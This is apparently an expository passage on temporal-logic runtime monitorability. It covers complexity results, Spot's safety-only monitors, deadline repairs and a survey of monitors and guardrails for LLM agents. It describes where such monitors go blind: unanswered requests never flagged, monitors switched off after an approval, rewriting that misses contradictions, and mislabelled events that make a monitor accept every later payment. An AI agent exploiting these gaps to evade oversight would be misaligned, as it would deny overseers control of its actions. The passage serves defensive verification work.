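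The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the paper gives no measurements. Havelund and Peled argue that this may be acceptable because the check runs before monitoring starts and LTL specifications are often short, which agrees with the benchmark results. They also suggest using the two automata while the system runs, so that monitoring can stop once no verdict is possible. It is better to build the automata in advance for this, because processing each new event then takes at most exponential time in the length of the formula. Searching for possible future verdicts after every event could take doubly exponential time per event.

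The same paper claims that deciding monitorability for LTL is EXPSPACE-complete, which contradicts the PSPACE argument given earlier. Its hardness proof assumes that if φ is satisfiable and Fφ is monitorable, then φ has a good prefix. The formula φ = (p ↔ GF b) is a counterexample. It has no good prefix, because no finite word determines whether GF b holds. If a run contains {p} followed by ∅, GF b has the same truth value at both steps, but p changes, so φ holds at exactly one of them and Fφ is true whatever happens later. Appending these two letters to any finite word therefore gives a good prefix for Fφ, so Fφ is monitorable.

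### Formulas that blow up

The benchmark contains few formulas of the kind that cause trouble. Only one of the 97 uses X, and it has the largest monitor in the LTL3 appendix. Three kinds of formula produce much larger monitors:

- **Long chains of X.** The monitor for the earlier formula F(b ∧ Xⁿb) has at least a million states for n = 20 and a billion for n = 30.
- **Comparisons between distant positions.** The earlier formulas that compare a final block with a list of blocks are of this kind. Havelund and Peled use a similar formula, whose length grows with the square of the block length.
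- **Many independent events.** The monitor for F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ has 2ⁿ states. With a separate transition for each letter, it has 4ⁿ transitions, or about a million for n = 10.

Deciding monitorability is nevertheless easy for all three kinds. The first and third pass the previous section's syntactic test for co-safety, and in Baader and Lippmann's encoding of the second, the single letter ∅ is enough to decide monitorability. It therefore makes sense to try the syntactic rules and a few guessed words before starting a general-purpose tool, which could run out of memory building a monitor that isn't needed for the decision.

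If the monitor is too large to build, a program can still produce verdicts by tracking the current sets of NBA states, as Bauer and colleagues' implementation does. This avoids the second exponential increase in memory, but it does not decide monitorability, which depends on all the sets that could still be reached.

None of these tools uses the search over pairs of types from the section on complexity bounds. That search has a much better worst case than building a monitor, but it may be slower on ordinary formulas. For a formula with 20 subformulas, its table can have up to 4²⁰ entries, about a trillion, while the automata for formulas of similar size in the benchmark have at most a few dozen states. An implementation would have to generate only the pairs it needs.

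### What Spot's monitors leave out

Spot is a widely used library for LTL and automata, and it can turn any LTL formula into a monitor. Successfully building one does not show that the formula is monitorable. According to Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, the construction has five steps:

1. Translate the formula into a generalised Büchi automaton.
2. Remove the parts that cannot reach an accepting cycle.
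3. Drop the acceptance condition.
4. Apply the subset construction.
5. Minimise the result.

The monitor reports a violation when it has no transition for the next letter. This is half of the construction in LTL3 tools. The monitor detects every bad prefix but no good prefix, because it never uses an automaton for ¬φ. Dropping the acceptance condition replaces the property with the smallest safety property that contains it.

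Spot's example is G(press → red U green), which requires the red light to stay on after the button is pressed until the green light comes on. The monitor reports a violation if red goes off before green comes on. If red stays on forever and green never comes on, the run violates the formula, but the monitor reports nothing.

For other formulas, the monitor alone cannot determine whether the formula is monitorable. F done and GF b both produce a one-state monitor that accepts every run and never reports anything, but only F done is monitorable. Similarly, a ∧ XGF b and the plain formula a produce the same monitor, which only checks the first letter, but only the second formula is monitorable.

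In Spot, "monitorable" means "safety", and the recommended check is a safety test in its formula filter, ltlfilt. A formula that passes is also monitorable in the sense used here, because all safety properties are. A formula that fails may or may not be monitorable. The button formula, for example, fails the test but is monitorable, because appending {press} to any finite word produces a bad prefix.

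We can still use Spot for most of a complete test by generating deterministic monitors for both φ and ¬φ. The first gets stuck exactly on the bad prefixes of φ, and the second exactly on the good ones. Running the two side by side gives the full monitor. The formula is monitorable if and only if, from every reachable pair of states, some finite word makes one of the two get stuck. For example, GF b is not monitorable because neither monitor ever gets stuck, while F done is monitorable because the monitor for its negation gets stuck as soon as done occurs.

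Monic performs the whole test and is available online. LTL3 tools also require no extra programming, but the user has to look for a ?-trap in the monitor they produce.

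## What does a yes or a no tell someone about to deploy an agent?

Since the check takes a fraction of a second on ordinary formulas, a company can run it on every rule that a software agent has to follow. Suppose the agent pays invoices, manages files and replies to customers. Each event is one step of the run, and the propositions pay, approve, delete, request and answer record what happens at that step. The company considers four requirements:

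1. ¬pay W approve: no payment happens before an approval.
2. G(request → F answer): every request eventually gets an answer.
3. (¬pay W approve) ∧ G(request → F answer): both of the above.
4. G ¬delete ∧ G(request → F answer): the agent never deletes anything, and every request eventually gets an answer.

W means "until, or forever", so φ W ψ stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ. Requirement 1 therefore allows a run with no approval if it also has no payment.

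### Running the search

All four requirements have small deterministic Büchi automata, so the linear-time search that works on such automata decides whether each one is monitorable. The automaton for the response rule is in "clear" when no request is open and in "pending" otherwise, and only "clear" is accepting. The automaton for the payment rule starts in "waiting" and moves to "approved" if an approval comes first or to "dead" if a payment does. The automaton for requirement 3 combines these two, and the one for requirement 4 adds a "dead" state to the response rule's automaton.

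| Requirement | Accepts nothing from | Accepts everything from | States with no path to either | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dead | approved | none | yes |
| 2 | none | none | clear, pending | no |
| 3 | dead | none | approved and clear, approved and pending | no |
| 4 | dead | none | none | yes |

For requirement 1, {pay} is a bad prefix and {approve} is a good one. Until one of these events occurs, both verdicts are still possible. For requirement 2, every finite word is ugly, as the first section showed.

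For requirement 3, {pay} is still a bad prefix, but {approve} is ugly. The approval permanently satisfies the payment rule, so only the response rule remains, and no finite word can determine whether that rule holds. For requirement 4, appending {delete} to any finite word makes it a bad prefix, so there are no ugly prefixes.

On the run {request}{approve}{pay}{delete}…, the monitor for requirement 1 switches to ⊤ at the second step, and the monitor for requirement 4 switches to ⊥ at the fourth. The other two output ? throughout. If the run begins with {pay} instead, the monitors for requirements 1 and 3 output ⊥ immediately.

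### What a yes leaves open

Requirements 3 and 4 get opposite answers, but neither requirement's monitor can ever report an unanswered request. The monitor for requirement 3 catches every early payment, as a monitor for requirement 1 alone would. The monitor for requirement 4 catches every deletion and nothing else. It has two states and is identical to the monitor for G ¬delete. The answers differ only because no payment can be early after an approval, while a deletion always remains possible.

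A stricter payment rule would turn the third answer into a yes. Under requirement 1, a single approval covers all later payments, which is probably not what the company wants. A rule that demands a new approval for each payment is

(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)).

Two payments in a row now violate the rule at any point in the run, so the conjunction of this rule and the response rule is monitorable, but the monitor still doesn't report unanswered requests.

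A yes therefore means only that some continuation would produce a verdict. The agent may never produce that continuation, and the verdict may concern a part of the specification that nobody was worried about. In the extreme case Diekert and colleagues describe, the property has a forbidden factor, which is a finite word that no satisfying run contains. As an earlier section showed, one such word is enough to make a property monitorable, whatever else it requires.

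The forbidden factor in requirement 4, {delete}, is at least an event worth detecting, but other forbidden factors may not be. Diekert and colleagues imagine a language encoded in printable ASCII characters. The 7-bit code has 33 other characters, and a monitor could just wait for one of them. Such a monitor would be small and correct, but it would not even check the text's basic syntax.

Adding an unused letter to the alphabet has the same effect, as the first section showed with the letter c. This can easily happen by accident with agents. Suppose the system logs one event at a time, and someone writes that fact into the specification:

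G ¬(request ∧ answer) ∧ G(request → F answer).

Over the full alphabet this formula is monitorable, because the letter {request, answer} violates it. But the system can never produce that letter. Over the three letters it can produce, ∅, {request} and {answer}, the formula is non-monitorable, which is the result the company needs. The alphabet should include every event that could happen, even a forbidden one such as {delete}, but no combination that the logging software prevents.

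Diekert and colleagues call the definition itself "not robust" for this reason, and they leave open whether a more robust notion would still be useful.

A simple precaution is to check each conjunct separately. For requirement 4, the answer is yes for G ¬delete and no for the response rule, so the company can see which half will never produce a verdict. It also helps to determine which verdicts are possible, as the four-valued test by Chen and colleagues does. A monitor for requirement 4 can report a violation but never satisfaction, so code that waits for a ⊤ would never run.

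### Setting a deadline

After a no, the most direct repair is to replace "eventually" with "within k steps". For k = 3, the response rule becomes

G(request → (answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X(answer ∨ X answer)))).

This is a safety property, like the ten-step example in the first section. With this change, requirements 2, 3 and 4 are all safety properties, so they are monitorable, and their monitors report late answers.

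This nested formula contains k copies of X, so its length grows linearly with k. Writing the options out as answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer and so on takes k(k + 1)/2 copies, which for k = 100 is 5,050 instead of 100.

The monitor grows linearly too. One answer settles all open requests, and the oldest open request has the earliest deadline, so the monitor only has to count down the steps left for that one. It needs a state for "no open request", k states for the countdown and one for ⊥. Similar rules can be much more expensive:

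| Rule | Monitor states | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an answer within k steps | k + 2 | 12 | 22 |
| three kinds of request, each with its own kind of answer within k steps | (k + 1)³ + 1 | 1,332 | 9,262 |
| an answer exactly k steps later | 2ᵏ + 1 | 1,025 | 1,048,577 |

In the second row, a single monitor has to combine three independent countdowns. Three separate monitors would detect the same violations with 3(k + 2) states in total, or 66 for k = 20. In the last row, the monitor has to store which of the last k steps contained a request.

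A deadline of k steps makes the requirement stricter, because an answer at step k + 1 counts as a violation. The company also has to decide what counts as a step. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that filters an agent's events before passing them to each monitor, so a limit of six steps means six events that pass the filter. Ferrando warns that discarding diagnostic events can make an approval look more recent than it is. The same filtering delays the alarm for a missed response deadline. If the agent hangs and produces no events, the countdown stops, so a deadline in minutes needs regular clock events or a timed logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses one such logic, metric first-order temporal logic, in an offline study of tool-using agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC.

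If the agent works in sessions, the end of the session can serve as the deadline. Let end be a proposition that holds when the session closes. The rule

G(request → (¬end U answer))

requires an answer before the session is over. It is monitorable, because appending {request}{end} to any finite word gives a bad prefix. Nobody has to choose a number k, but the violation comes to light only when the session closes. An agent that runs indefinitely could still leave a request open forever without a verdict.

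### Keeping the monitor and switching it off

The company can also deploy the monitor for requirement 3 as it is, because an early payment still produces a verdict, which makes the requirement at least weakly monitorable. Requirement 2 isn't even weakly monitorable, so its monitor would waste memory from the first step.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) adds a fourth monitor output, "give up", for ?-traps, the states from which the monitor can't reach a verdict. For requirement 3, the new monitor outputs ? until the first approval and then outputs "give up", so the system can delete it.

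Their main example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. The rover may keep reporting low radiation until it reports a high or medium level. After a high reading, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must keep inspecting the tanks forever. The monitor can confirm the move to the decontamination zone, and it reports a violation if any other event interrupts the low readings. It gives up after a medium reading. If the rule is simply that the rover must inspect tank 1 infinitely often, the monitor gives up at the start.

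*Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) develops the same idea for properties in general, including ones that LTL cannot express. A program that switches off a monitor should record doing so. After the approval in requirement 3, nothing is checking the response rule, and someone who sees only "no violation" in the log could think the rule is still being checked.

### What monitors for language-model agents check

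Temporal logic has become the main specification language for verifying agents built on large language models, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Most rules in recent systems concern past events. Before the agent makes a tool call, the monitor checks whether the required events have already happened.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates rules such as "authenticate first" into first-order logic and checks them before each call. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use past-time temporal operators and prove that their checking procedure matches the logic's definition. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which applies past-time LTL to conversations. The survey also lists "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a past-time property. The deadline makes this possible because a monitor can look back after k steps to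 see whether the alarm fired.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as first-order formulas over the list of calls. In its airline example, before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that none of its flights has been flown. The formula compares reservation numbers, which plain LTL over a fixed set of propositions cannot do in general. The rule is still a safety property, because a cancellation without the check produces a bad prefix. On 207 tasks, the system violated no policy rule and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best competing methods.

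Backward-looking rules like these don't need a monitorability check, because all safety properties are monitorable. The check matters for systems that also accept obligations about the future, and two recent systems include rules that closely resemble requirements 1 and 2.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents the first, ContrAgent, which uses LTL on finite traces. One of its rules, that a refund may only follow a policy check, is requirement 1 with different names. With ContrAgent, the agent left 98% of forbidden tasks undone in a customer-service benchmark, up from 32%, and its success rate on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%.

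Xiao et al. also allow rules with the shape of requirement 2, such as a confirmation after every refund. No finite prefix can refute such a rule, so at the end of a session the program reminds the agent of any open obligation and counts a failure if the agent still does nothing. He et al. look for such omissions before the agent makes any tool call, by checking whether its plan includes the actions that the rules require. ContrAgent also has a one-step version, G(trigger → X tool). This is the deadline rule with the response due at exactly the next step, so after the trigger the monitor rejects any other action.

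*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents the second system, TRAC, which supports full LTL with the three verdicts ⊤, ⊥ and ?. Its running example, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, again has the form of requirement 2. Under the three-valued definition, the verdict on this rule is ? after every finite log, whether the company pays the invoice the same day or never.

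TRAC's prediction feature cannot help with the invoice rule. It samples the agent's possible next steps, computes the resulting verdicts, and intervenes if a bad pattern of verdicts is likely enough. Under this rule, every sample leads to the same verdict, so the estimate does not depend on what the agent does. This problem does not affect the paper's package-delivery experiment, whose rules are safety properties, such as delivering one package before another or loading a package at most once.

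Neither paper describes a monitorability check before deployment. ContrAgent checks that each rule can be satisfied and that the rules do not conflict, but requirement 2 passes both tests. A conflict check is still worthwhile because both systems monitor by rewriting the formula after each step, and this method can miss a verdict. For example, G ¬delete ∧ F delete is contradictory, so even the empty word is a bad prefix. But the rewriting rules leave the formula unchanged on every step without a deletion, so the monitor reports nothing.

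A permanent verdict can cause trouble when the program uses it to block calls. Suppose the agent attempts a payment before approval and the program stops it. If the monitor counts the attempt as a payment, it outputs ⊥ from then on, and the program will also refuse a later payment that has approval. Ferrando therefore recommends checking each new call against the calls that actually took effect. ContrAgent similarly removes the rejected call from the trace. Neither approach can enforce requirement 2, because no single call violates it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies the related question of which policies a guardrail can enforce.

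Monitorability also assumes that the monitor sees the right letters. TRAC can use a language model to decide which propositions hold at each step. In the package-delivery experiment, the models labelled propositions with 77–79% accuracy, compared with 87–99% in the other two environments. If a model wrongly labels a step as an approval, the monitor for requirement 1 moves to ⊤ and accepts every later payment. Ferrando makes the related point that an agent's own claim that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.
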